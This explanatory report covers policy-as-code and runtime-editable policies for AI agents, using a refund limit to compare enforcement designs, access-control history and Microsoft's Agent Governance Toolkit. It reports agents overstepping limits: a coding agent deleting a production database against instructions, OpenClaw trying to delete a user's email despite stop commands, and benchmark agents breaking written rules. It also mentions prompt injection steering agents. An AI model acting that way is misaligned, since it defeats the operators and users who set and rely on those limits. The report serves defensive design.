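# Policy-as-code and runtime-editable policies for AI agents

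## What an agent policy is and how a change to it takes effect

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as looking up an order, sending an email, running a command or refunding a customer. The model acts by producing a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. Other software then executes the request. An agent *policy* is a set of machine-enforced rules that determines which tool calls the system allows, which it refuses and which it holds for a person's approval. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) surveyed how people who build AI applications use the word "policy" and found that they also apply it to privacy law, a chatbot's tone and service-level agreements. Baracaldo settled on defining it as requirements that a machine can enforce once somebody has specified them.

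Organisations manage such rules in two broad ways. Under *policy-as-code*, they write the rules in a machine-readable language and version, review, test and deploy the files as they would software. An authorised person, such as a security analyst or an operations manager, can change a *runtime-editable policy* on the running system without deploying anything. A single product may offer both.

A shop might let its customer-service agent issue refunds under $500, an example adapted from *Writing policies in natural language*, part of AWS's manual for a service that controls agents' tool calls. If too many ordinary refunds end up in a queue for staff, the business may want to raise the limit to $750. If a fraud alert comes in, it has to lower the limit to $100 at once. Each change means editing one number, but a delay does far more harm when lowering the limit, and a mistake does more harm when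 raising it.

### Instructions and enforced rules

The easiest place to write the $500 limit is the agent's prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation starts. The model reads the limit along with the customer's messages and the results of earlier calls, and its output usually respects the limit. But the payment function doesn't check the limit, so if the model produces a call for $900, the function pays $900. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Model errors can defeat it, and so can prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. She blames this kind of enforcement for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

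An instruction can also disappear from the text the model works from. Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing it with a shorter text. In her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the instruction was lost when this happened. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent tried to delete her mail despite repeated commands to stop.

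Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured this kind of failure in simulated customer service. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark whose booking tools execute any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. With a small model, GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error. The researchers then added four short checks, written in ordinary code, that compared the proposed tool call with the database before it ran. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and by almost the same amount in a larger repeat.

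Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, a preprint from the company Corners, report a bigger effect on rule-breaking itself. On the same airline tasks, 66.3% of an unguarded agent's record-changing calls broke the written rules, against 2.6% with an external check in place. (A more lenient reading of one rule, about asking the customer for confirmation, brings the first figure down to 36.8%.)

Both studies used models much weaker than the strongest now in service. Better models probably break such rules less often, so these percentages will become outdated, but the case for an outside check doesn't rest on them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything and puts the whole enforcement layer outside it, so protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack or obeying a written instruction.

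Another way to get a hard limit is to write the $500 test into the refund function. Reddy and colleagues found that their checks added little in a retail simulation whose tools already had such tests built in. But the limit is then part of the payment software, so changing it requires a new release. Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose open-source policy engine, and its *Philosophy* makes this the main argument for keeping rules separate from the service they govern, so that the people responsible for the rules can read, change and distribute them independently.

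### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer asks for a $620 refund for a broken dishwasher when the limit is $500. The model produces a call to the refund function with the order number and the amount. The *enforcement point* intercepts the call before it reaches the function. It may be a gateway, a server through which all tool traffic passes, or a hook inside the program that runs the agent. Somebody has to install it. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in point for evaluating policy before a call runs.

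The enforcement point sends a description of the call to the *decision point*, the policy engine, which evaluates the rules and returns an answer. AI SDK is a software toolkit for building agents, and its *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* documents a set-up in which the description contains the tool's name, its arguments, details such as the user's role, and the full history of messages and earlier calls. A refund rule that checks only the current call would stop a payment of $620 but allow two of $310, whereas a rule with access to the history can cap the running total.

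The engine can return *allow*, *deny* or *requires approval*, which pauses the run until a person responds. Here it returns *deny*, so the enforcement point blocks the call and the model receives a refusal with a reason. The model can then explain the refusal to the customer or pass the case to staff.

Finally, the system writes an entry in the *decision log*. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* shows one such entry from a developer's test of Amazon's service. It contains a time stamp, a request number and the reason for the refusal, "no determining policies", meaning that no rule had permitted the call. Amazon's engine uses *default deny*, which refuses any call that no rule permits. AI SDK instead allows calls that match no rule, unless the rules include a line to refuse them.

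Designers must also decide what happens when a check fails to run. AI SDK blocks the call if it can't reach the policy engine. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) makes the same choice, even though it reduces availability. Reddy and colleagues instead let the call go ahead if one of their checks crashed, because they wanted to avoid new false refusals. If the shop's engine failed, the first approach would stop all refunds, while the second would allow refunds of any size.

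The check covers only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also has a general tool for sending web requests, and the payment service accepts them, the model can pay a refund without calling the refund function. AI SDK advises developers to unpack such indirect calls, apply the same rule to them, and refuse any they can't unpack cleanly.

### What "static" and "dynamic" run together

A policy designer can choose separately what language the rules are written in, where the engine evaluates them, and how a change reaches the engine. People often sort policies into static and dynamic ones, but those two words cover all three choices.

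The policy may be a plain list of permitted tools in the YAML data format, or a set of rules in a dedicated language such as Rego or Cedar. The engine may run inside the agent's own process, next to it on the same machine, or as a shared service across a network. A change may arrive with a new release of the agent, in a package of rules that the engine downloads at intervals, or when someone saves an edit in a web console.

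With AI SDK, a developer can deploy the same Rego file in two ways. One is to compile it and load it into the agent's process, then do both again to change something like a refund limit. The other is to serve it from a running Open Policy Agent server, where an edit applies to every agent that queries the server, without a redeployment, but each decision requires a network round trip. The rule's text is the same either way, so reading it doesn't show how soon an edit would take effect. The engine also doesn't determine who makes the edit. An older manual page, Open Policy Agent's *How does OPA work*, gives both deployment software and human administrators as examples of who might add or remove policies.

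A rule written as code can read the facts it depends on from separate data. For example, it can require a refund to be below the current limit and look that limit up. Open Policy Agent can get such data in several ways: other software can push it into the engine, the engine can fetch it periodically, the enforcement point can send it with each request, or the rule can query an outside service during evaluation. If the $500 limit is stored as data, an operations manager can raise it without changing the reviewed rule. This is convenient, but if a team reviews only the Rego code and lets anyone edit the data, changes to the refund limit go unreviewed.

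### Raising the limit and cutting it

On the repository route, an employee changes 500 to 750 in the rule file and proposes the change. A colleague compares the old and new versions, and an automated system runs tests, for instance that a refund of $749 goes through and one of $751 doesn't. After approval, a pipeline deploys the new version and the engines load it. This may take minutes in one organisation and days in another. On the console route, someone with the right permission opens a web page, types 750 and saves. The new limit applies from the next refund, or shortly after if several copies of the engine have to pick up the change.

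The slower route looks like the better choice for the raise. Waiting a day takes some staff time and leaves some customers impatient. Typing 7500 by mistake could cost a good deal of money before anyone noticed, and a second reader or a test would probably catch it. People miss smaller mistakes more easily. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below 500. An engine applies the rule as written, so a customer entitled to exactly $500 is refused.

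The fraud alert reverses the trade-off. Every hour at the old limit allows more fraudulent refunds, while an overly strict rule leads to refusals, which the shop can put right later. Overly strict rules can still cause serious problems. While developing their system, Yu and colleagues found a rule that refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had done its job correctly. Another candidate rule, meant to make agents authenticate the customer before any action, also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past that point. Someone writing an emergency rule in ten minutes could make the same mistake and block all refunds.

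A person in a hurry can also misjudge how rules combine. AWS explains that Cedar allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Suppose an analyst responds to the alert by adding a rule that permits refunds under $100. The limit stays at $500, because the existing reviewed rule still permits refunds under that amount. A rule that forbids refunds of $100 or more would lower the limit without changing the reviewed rule, and the analyst could delete the new rule when the alert is over.

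Some systems offer a *dry run* before enforcing an edit, in which the engine evaluates the new rules and logs the results without acting on them. AI SDK recommends one for every new policy, because a first version almost always refuses calls its author never meant to refuse. The old limit has to stay in force during the dry run, since the toolkit's dry-run mode by itself approves every call. This only delays the raise to $750, but it would defeat the purpose of the cut to $100, because calls above $100 could still go through.

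Neither route changes the prompt. If the prompt also mentions $500, which is reasonable as guidance, the agent may refuse the $620 dishwasher refund after the raise without sending the engine a call to allow. After the cut, the agent may promise a customer a $300 refund that the enforcement point then blocks.

### Five questions about any system

Real products mix features of the two routes. A console may require a second person's approval, and a repository may let an on-call engineer skip that approval. It is therefore more useful to ask the same five questions about each system than to classify it as one route or the other. The two routes, in their simplest forms, compare as follows for the refund limit.

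| Question | Repository and deployment | Console and save |
|---|---|---|
| Who may edit? | People who can propose changes to the repository | People whose account carries the editing permission |
| Who reviews? | A colleague, with automated tests | Possibly nobody |
| When does the change take effect? | When the engines load the deployed version | On saving, or once every engine has picked it up |
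| What does the system record? | Author, approver, exact text and usually a reason | Whatever the product's audit trail keeps |
| How does someone reverse it? | Restore the earlier version and deploy again | Enter the old number, or restore a saved version if there is one |

The first row is often the selling point. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises that security, compliance and operations teams can define rules without modifying the agent's code. These teams hear about fraud first, but they may be less used to testing a rule before it goes live.

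A policy change may not apply to actions already in progress. For example, a $300 refund may be waiting for a manager's approval when the limit drops to $100. If the engine checked the refund before the change and doesn't check it again, the payment goes out under the old rule.

A full account of a policy decision needs both a decision log and a *change record*. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a log that contains, for each request, the input, the answer, the client that made the request and the revision of the rule package in use. An investigator can use this log to establish that a $620 refund went through under revision 48 and that revision 47 would have stopped it. The change record contains no refunds, but it shows who wrote revision 48, why, and who approved it. The revision number links the two records. If either that number or the change record is missing, the shop can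 list every payment made under the wrong limit but can't tell how the limit came to be wrong.

Reversing a policy change doesn't undo the payments made under it. If the refund limit was $7,500 for an afternoon, putting it back to $750 stops further losses, but someone still has to find the refunds already paid in the decision log and try to recover them. The emergency cut is easier to undo because the shop can still pay the customers it refused, provided someone remembers to restore the limit once the alert is over.

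## How earlier access-control systems governed changes to permissions

An agent that pays refunds needs the right to use the payment function, while the operations manager who raises its refund limit needs the right to change what the agent may do. Computer scientists were distinguishing between these rights by the 1970s, when many users shared one machine and its files. The right to grant access is harder to control, because whoever receives access may be able to pass it on.

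### A matrix of rights

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formalized the problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model is a table, the *access matrix*, with a row for each subject (such as a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. In one of their examples, a process named Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and then lets a process named Joe execute Code and read Data.

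| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix shows who can do what at one moment, and a fixed set of commands determines how it can change. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. In the example, the CONFER command lets a subject that has *own* for a file enter *read*, *write* or *execute* for that file in another subject's row. Sam can therefore let Joe read Data, and can take the right back with the REMOVE command. Joe doesn't have *own* for Data, so he can't give anyone else the right to read it.

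The model tracks rights but not the movement of information, so Joe could still copy the contents of Data into a new file of his own and let others read the copy.

### The safety question

Before giving someone a right, a user may want to know who else could end up with it. Harrison and colleagues call this the question of *safety*. An access matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that didn't already contain it. The question can also be limited to one particular file.

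Any useful system lets somebody grant rights, so the test means little unless it excludes the subjects who are trusted not to misuse theirs. For Data, this requires taking Sam out of the matrix. Without Sam, Joe can't give anyone else the right to read Data, so the grant is safe. If the system also had a command that let any reader of a file add another reader, Joe could pass the right to a third subject, who could pass it to a fourth.

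Sam can work this out by hand, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system and every starting matrix. Their proof builds a protection system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape, and its rights to itself represent the symbol in that cell. For the cell the machine is reading, they also represent the machine's state. The right *own* links each cell to the next, and each command carries out one step of the computation. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict that for every machine, so none can decide safety for every protection system.

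The question becomes decidable under some restrictions. If each command makes only one change to the matrix, the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right is no longer than roughly the number of rights times the number of cells, so a program can search all sequences up to that length. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected a faulty assumption in part of the proof for this case.

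If commands can make several changes but can't create subjects or objects, the matrix has finitely many possible states, so an algorithm can again decide safety. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on large cases. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from the textbook *Computer Security*, however, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

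This result rules out a universal checker that would accept any set of granting rules and report where rights could spread. A designer who wants a checker with that guarantee has to restrict the granting rules first. Harrison and colleagues stress that someone could still prove that a particular system is safe.

### Limits on who may assign roles

A matrix with a row for every employee becomes unmanageable in a large company. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as Refund Clerk, and makes people members of those roles. Somebody then has to decide who may put whom in which role. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) describes a model that also uses roles to control who can make these assignments. Its three components govern how administrators assign users to roles, assign permissions to roles, and arrange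 roles in a hierarchy.

A rule for assigning users to roles specifies an administrative role, a condition that the user must already meet, and the range of roles that the administrator may assign. The refund shop might let an operations administrator make someone a Limit Editor only if that person already belongs to Operations and isn't a Limit Reviewer. A rule for removing users from roles specifies only the administrative role and the range, with no condition on the user.

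The example rule still lets an administrator appoint someone as editor first and as reviewer afterwards, unless the rule for reviewers contains the reverse condition. This is a small version of the safety question, since each step is legitimate but the sequence produces a result the shop wanted to prevent. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes how Schaad and Moffett checked for this problem by translating role assignments, ARBAC97 rules and separation requirements into Alloy, a modelling language.

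ARBAC97 restricts who may administer permissions. XACML, an XML-based language for access rules that the standards body OASIS published in 2003, divides the access-control software into separate components. Besides the decision and enforcement points, these include a *policy administration point*, where people write the rules, and a *policy information point*, which supplies facts such as the user's role. Under the core standard, each organisation decides who may use the administration point and whether anyone checks the rules written there. Under an additional profile for version 3.0, a delegated policy counts only if a trusted policy authorised its issuer to write it.

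### Comparing two versions of a policy

Even an authorised editor can get a change wrong. Fisler and colleagues imagine a company that finds sensitive information on its public web page. The administrator quickly edits the policy, and the information is gone when someone reloads the page, but nobody knows what else the edit changed.

The tool Margrave performs *change-impact analysis*, which compares two versions of an XACML policy and lists the requests whose answers differ. Users don't have to specify in advance what the policy should achieve, which is useful because few organisations have a complete specification.

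Margrave creates a yes-or-no variable for each value that the policy mentions, such as "the role is student" or "the action is assign". It then turns the policy into a decision diagram, a branching series of these variables in which every path ends in *permit*, *deny* or *not applicable*. To compare two versions, it traverses both diagrams together and labels the end of each path with a pair of decisions, such as *deny* in the old version and *permit* in the new one. The result covers every combination of values, including untested ones.

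The paper's main example is a university's rules for grades. Students can receive final grades, and faculty can assign them. An editor adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades, but carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that only the new version permits. Four of them involve final grades, which the change shouldn't have affected.

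Fisler and colleagues also tried the tool on the rules of a working program for managing academic conferences. That policy needed 50 variables, which allow more than a quadrillion combinations. On an ordinary computer of the time, the tool loaded the policy in about two seconds and compared two versions in two milliseconds. Decision diagrams can grow exponentially in the worst case, but the one for this policy had only 1,268 nodes.

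The same method works on the refund limit. Suppose the current rule allows refunds under $500 on accounts that staff haven't flagged for suspected fraud, and the engine rejects all other refunds. An employee rewrites the rule to raise the limit to $750 and accidentally leaves out the fraud condition. Margrave couldn't process the amounts directly because it didn't support different data types or complex conditions, but dividing them into bands at $500 and $750 avoids this problem.

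| Refund | Account | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | Not flagged | Allow | Allow |
| Under $500 | Flagged | Deny | Allow |
| $500 to $749.99 | Not flagged | Deny | Allow |
| $500 to $749.99 | Flagged | Deny | Allow |
| $750 or more | Not flagged | Deny | Deny |
| $750 or more | Flagged | Deny | Deny |

The analysis would list the three rows in which the answer changes. Only the third row of the table is the raise the shop wanted, and the other two allow refunds to suspected fraudsters. A careful reviewer would notice the missing condition in a rule this short, but when a policy has dozens of rules that override one another, a harmful edit can look harmless.

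An empty list of changes can be just as informative. When the analyst in the earlier fraud alert added a rule permitting refunds under $100, comparing the policies before and after would have shown no changed decisions, a sign that the refund limit hadn't been lowered. A rule forbidding refunds of $100 or more would produce one change, from *allow* to *deny* for refunds between $100 and $499.99.

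The method can't find an error that both versions share. If both versions, like the AWS rule described earlier, wrongly refuse a refund of exactly the limit, that refund never appears in the list. The method can also miss a change to a limit stored as data, unless the analysis includes the old and new data as well as the rules. In *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies*, Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2006) studied the related problem of analysing a policy while the facts around it change.

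A list of changed requests is also a good source of tests. *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis* (Martin and Xie, 2007) uses such comparisons to generate test requests for XACML policies, because handwritten tests are tedious to produce and often miss some of a policy's behaviour. Cedar, the Amazon language in the earlier refund example, also supports automated analysis. But somebody still has to read the list and recognise which changes are wrong, and that depends on how administrators work.

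### What administrators do in practice

For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access to buildings or files at two universities and three non-profit organisations. They recruited participants through existing contacts and included no for-profit companies, so the interviews show what kinds of problems occur but give little idea of how common they are.

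According to the interviews, *policy makers*, who know who should have access, usually can't change the settings themselves. They rely on *policy implementers*, who can change the settings but don't know who should have access. One implementer sent policy makers access lists to check every month, but two of the recipients reviewed theirs only once or twice a year. They occasionally found someone who shouldn't have had access, which one of them put down to a "slip of the finger" by the implementer.

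Record-keeping was also weak. Of the 13 interviewees, 11 worked with at least one colleague who could change the same policy. One network administrator asked his colleagues to report every change to him and said his memory was the organisation's most complete documentation. His manager wanted him to write it down in case he had an accident. Exceptions made this worse because staff had to remember each one, and four implementers tried to ban them. Most interviewees kept the emails that requested a change, mainly to protect themselves if someone later blamed them for it.

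Failing to revoke old permissions can be expensive. Bauer and colleagues cite Société Générale, which reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion in 2008. An employee who had moved from monitoring trades to making them still had access rights from his old job. Those rights and his knowledge of the monitoring let him trade far beyond the bank's limits.

Bauer and colleagues recommended that systems require a documented reason before accepting a change and notify the other people who manage the policy. They also proposed that policy makers edit their own part of the policy directly, with implementers able to preview and approve the edit. This is close to a runtime-editable policy with a second person's approval. Their own earlier study provided some evidence for this approach. Policies in that study became less permissive when policy makers could edit them directly, contrary to the common worry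 that people outside the technical team will grant too much access.

Pressure to loosen permissions is strongest just after someone has been refused access. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) examined 486 cases in which a system blocked legitimate work, some of them from question-and-answer sites. In 38.1% of the cases, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration. Often the administrator had made changes by trial and error until the access worked, and had granted too much. Xu and colleagues blame this partly on refusal messages that contain too little information. Public help requests may over-represent difficult cases, so we can't use the percentage to estimate how often everyday fixes go wrong.

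Agent systems can produce equally uninformative refusals. The reason in the Amazon log entry quoted earlier, "no determining policies", doesn't identify which condition failed. A hurried operator could respond with a rule that permits far more than the one blocked refund.

Two small experiments suggest that people make far fewer insecure permission changes when they have better information. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou gave 32 administrators six real access problems. With more informative log messages, the number of insecure fixes fell from 27 to 1, and diagnosis took 64.2% less time on average. The same researchers tested a second tool, *Multiview*, which shows the effect of a proposed permission change. Among 20 participants, insecure fixes fell from 44.0% to 2.0%. The researchers were evaluating their own tools on selected problems,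 so gains in daily use may well be smaller.

More recent work suggests the difficulty persists. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026) analysed 316 posts from 2017 to 2023 about securing computer systems and found access control among the most challenging subjects. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff often leave changes to access settings untested or test them unsystematically by hand.

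Faulty changes can also be detected after they go live. In *Detecting Access Control Misconfigurations with Change Validation*, Xiang notes that such mistakes can go unnoticed until an attacker exploits them, and explores checks at different stages of a system's life. P-DIFF, a tool that Xiang and several colleagues published in 2019, infers the rules in force from the requests and responses recorded in the access log, and alerts administrators when those inferred rules change. They can then confirm that the change was intentional, or trace an attack back to the change that made it possible.

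This approach catches changes no matter how they were made, including direct edits that skipped the repository. But it learns only from requests, so if the shop's limit rises to $7,500 by mistake and nobody asks for a large refund for a week, the log won't show the error that week. Change-impact analysis would reveal the mistake before the rule went live, but only if the edit passed through a system that ran the analysis.

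### Formal change control and emergencies

Organisations with strict security requirements rely on formal controls as well as administrators' habits. SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, includes three controls directly about permission changes.

CM-3, on configuration change control, requires an organisation to decide which types of change need formal control. The organisation must review each proposed change of those types, consider its security and privacy effects, approve or reject it, record the decision and keep the records. CM-5 limits who can make changes, and one of its optional enhancements requires two people to authorise a change. AC-5, on separation of duties, requires the organisation to identify duties that different people should perform and to set up access rights accordingly. For example, the person who administers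 access control shouldn't also administer the audit records that would expose misuse of it.

Under these controls, one employee could propose a $750 refund limit and another could approve it, and neither could alter the change record. But CM-3 lets the shop decide which types of change to control, so a limit stored as data could still be changed without review.

Requiring approval before every change can also be too slow in an emergency. One interviewee in the study by Bauer and colleagues ran a laboratory full of expensive equipment and normally let only a few staff in. In a fire, he would trust many more people to enter and switch machines off. He wanted emergency-only access that alerted him immediately when someone used it. Another interviewee had improvised something similar by putting an extra code on every laboratory door. He gave it over the phone to maintenance or security staff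 who needed to get in at night, then changed it the next day.

*Break-glass access*, named after the glass on a fire alarm, lets an authorised person override the normal access rules. The system records the override and alerts others, and somebody reviews it afterwards. SP 800-53 includes an audited override among its optional enhancements. A good design also makes the extra access expire.

Unlike emergency access, which usually expands someone's permissions, the emergency cut to the refund limit reduces what the agent can do. Wrongly refused refunds are easier to correct than wrongly paid ones, so a shop could let one person lower the limit immediately, with a review afterwards, but require a second person's approval to raise it.

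### Which lessons depend on human users

The mathematical results apply whether a person or a program issues the commands. Harrison and colleagues ask whether some sequence of commands could leak a right, and change-impact analysis covers all possible requests, however unlikely. Covering unlikely requests matters more with agents, because an agent can try many unusual combinations quickly.

The safety test involves a judgement about trust, because whoever runs it removes the subjects they consider reliable from the matrix before looking for leaks. An employee with the right to grant access might reasonably count as reliable. An agent that reads customers' emails probably shouldn't, since an attacker could send an email that steers it into using any right it has.

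The field studies are mainly about people who edit permissions. As long as people write the rules for agents, there is little reason to expect fewer slips, forgotten exceptions or overly broad fixes. The findings about people who use permissions apply less well to agents. Two of the organisations in Bauer and colleagues' study relied on employees to notice when someone was in the wrong place, but no bystanders watch an agent's tool calls. An employee who is refused access phones an administrator, who can ask what the employee was trying to do. An agent may instead report the failure to the customer or try another tool, and the administrator may learn of the refusal only from the decision log.

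Reviewing emergency overrides afterward also works partly by deterrence. Employees who use one know that a colleague will ask about it and that they could be fired for a bad answer. An agent faces no comparable consequence, so the right to override is probably best left with people.

Separation of duties also needs some adaptation for AI agents. Suppose a coding agent acts with the permissions of an employee who can edit the refund policy. The agent's row in the access matrix then contains the right to write the policy file, so the agent can change its own limits. If a second agent with the same employee's permissions approves the edit, the record shows two steps, but no second person has checked the change.

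## YAML, Rego and Cedar in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

To review a change to the refund limit, a colleague has to understand the rule's format. Agent policies are commonly written as lists of rules in YAML, in Open Policy Agent's language Rego, or in Amazon's Cedar. The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft released as open source in April 2026, accepts all three, so they can be compared on the same rule. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit attaches to existing agent frameworks through their own extension points. It is still in preview, and its specification for YAML rules is a draft, so details may change.

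### From an action to a decision

In the toolkit, a component called the policy evaluator decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. The host, the program that runs the agent, passes it a *context*, a set of named values such as the tool's name and the user's role. The evaluator tries its YAML rules first and then any Rego or Cedar engine that the developer has registered. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 08 — OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends*, the host always gets back the same kind of object, which records whether the action is allowed, which rule or engine produced the decision, the action taken, a reason and an audit log entry. A team can therefore move a rule from YAML to Rego without changing the code that acts on the result.

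Microsoft supplies ready-made middleware for its own Agent Framework, code that runs around each use of the agent. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine*, when a message arrives, the middleware writes an audit entry, builds a context and calls the evaluator. If the evaluator denies the message, the agent never runs and the caller receives the reason. Otherwise, the agent starts, and another layer checks each tool call against lists of permitted and forbidden tools.

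Neither of these layers can enforce a refund limit by itself. The first layer's context contains the agent, the message, the time and a few similar values, but no refund amount, because the model hasn't yet asked for a refund. The later check covers only which tool the model is calling. To enforce the limit, a developer has to call the evaluator again just before the refund function runs and include the tool's name and the amount in the context. The examples below assume this extra call is in place.

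### The refund limit in each format

This YAML policy allows refunds under $500 and refuses everything else:

```yaml
version: "1.0"
name: refund-limit
rules:
  - name: other-tools
    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: ne, value: issue_refund}
    action: deny
    priority: 100
  - name: small-refunds
    condition: {field: amount, operator: lt, value: 500}
    action: allow
    priority: 90
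defaults:
  action: deny
```

The first two lines give the version of the format and a name for the audit log. Each rule has a name, a condition, an action and a priority. A condition compares one field from the context with a fixed value (`ne` means "not equal", `lt` "less than"). The evaluator checks the rules from highest to lowest priority and stops at the first one whose condition holds. So `other-tools` refuses every call that isn't a refund, and `small-refunds` allows the remaining calls if the amount is under 500. A $620 refund matches neither rule and gets the default answer, `deny`.

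The policy needs two rules because a condition can test only one field and, according to Microsoft's tutorial, YAML can't combine conditions across fields. Ordering the rules works around this limit, but a reader then has to work out which calls the earlier rules have already removed. If someone swapped the two priorities, the policy would allow any tool call with an amount under 500, whether or not it was a refund.

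In Rego, both conditions fit in one rule:

```rego
package agentos

default allow = false

allow {
    input.tool_name == "issue_refund"
    input.amount < 500
}
```

The `package` line names the policy, and the toolkit by default asks for the value of `allow` in the package `agentos`. The `default` line makes that value false unless a rule makes it true. `input` is the context, and both lines inside the braces must hold. A second `allow` block would be an alternative, so satisfying either block would be enough. (The example uses the syntax of Microsoft's tutorial. Since version 1.0, Open Policy Agent has expected the word `if` before the opening brace.)

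The Cedar version is closer to a sentence:

```cedar
permit(
    principal,
    action == Action::"IssueRefund",
    resource
) when {
    context.amount < 500
};
```

Every Cedar request has a principal (whoever is acting), an action and a resource (whatever the action affects). The bare words `principal` and `resource` match any agent and any order. The toolkit turns the tool name `issue_refund` into `IssueRefund`. The `when` clause adds the condition on the amount. The policy has no default line because Cedar denies requests by default. Cedar's ordinary numbers are whole numbers, so a real shop would probably send amounts in cents.

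### Conflicts, missing data and errors

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) is the draft specification for the evaluator, and it sets the rules in the YAML column below.

| Situation | YAML rules | Rego | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | The default in the file, or *allow* if the file gives none | The default that the author declares | Refuse |
| Order of rules | Highest priority first, and the first match decides | No effect, apart from `else` chains | No effect |
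| One rule allows and another refuses | The higher priority wins | The author has to write how they combine | The refusal wins |
| A value is missing | The condition is false | The condition fails, but `not` in front of it succeeds | The engine skips the rule |

To cut the limit to $100 after the fraud alert, an analyst using Cedar only has to add a rule that forbids refunds of $100 or more, as described earlier. In YAML, a similar `deny` rule works only if its priority is above 90. Otherwise, `small-refunds` matches first and a $300 refund still goes out.

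In Rego, a new `deny` block has no effect on its own, because the toolkit queries only `allow` by default and Rego gives neither name a special meaning. Unless the `allow` rule already includes a "not `deny`" condition, the analyst must add one. Microsoft's tutorial contains this mistake. Its sample policy has a `deny` block for requests of more than 8,192 tokens, but no `allow` rule refers to that block, so a 10,000-token web search would be allowed.

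When several policies apply to one call, the toolkit also offers four strategies for resolving conflicts. Suppose a company-wide rule with priority 100 refuses refunds of $100 or more, and an older exception with priority 50 allows one agent to pay refunds under $500. That agent can't pay a $300 refund under the default strategy, where the higher priority wins, or under "deny overrides". Under "allow overrides" or "most specific wins", the agent can pay it despite the alert. A developer chooses the strategy in the host's code, so someone reading only the policy files can't tell which policy will win.

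A shop should write its limits as conditions on a permission where it can, so that missing data blocks a refund rather than allowing it. If the payment team renames `amount` to `refund_amount`, all three policies above refuse every refund, and staff would hear about it quickly. If the shop had instead allowed all refunds and added a rule against those of $500 or more, that rule would stop applying after the renaming in all three formats, and the agent could pay refunds of any size.

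The draft specification has conflicting rules for engine failures. Under one clause, the evaluator skips a Rego or Cedar engine that returns an error and, if every engine fails, uses the default, which is *allow* unless someone has changed it. Under another, the evaluator must refuse the call if it can't communicate with an engine. Setting the default to `deny` gives the same result under both clauses if the host uses only one such engine. With several, a later engine can still allow the call under the first clause after an earlier one has failed.

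The default also depends on how the files are loaded. If a host loads several YAML files as one list, the first file loaded sets the default. If the files sit in nested folders, the most specific folder sets it. As the draft reads, a team that adds a folder-level file with one extra prohibition and no default would change a company-wide default of `deny` to `allow` for that folder.

### A rule that compares an order with a refund

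Suppose the shop also wants each refund to cover only items that the customer ordered. The rule has to find the order and compare two sets of items. In Rego, the shop would add four lines inside the existing `allow` block:

```rego
claimed := {x | x := input.items[_]}
ordered := {x | x := data.orders[input.order_id].items[_]}
count(claimed) > 0
count(claimed - ordered) == 0
```

The first line collects the items in the refund request. The second looks up the order in `data`, the store of facts that the engine keeps alongside its rules, and collects the items in it. The third, which is easy to forget, checks that the request lists at least one item. The last subtracts the order's items from the requested items and checks that nothing is left. Without the third line, a refund request with no items would pass, because the subtraction would leave nothing.

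Cedar can make the same comparison with `context.ordered.containsAll(context.items)` in the `when` clause, though this too accepts an empty list. But Cedar can't fetch the order, so the host has to look it up and send the list with the request. Cedar also has no loops or sums, so the host would have to add up a customer's refunds before a rule could cap the total. These restrictions help make mathematical analysis of Cedar policies possible.

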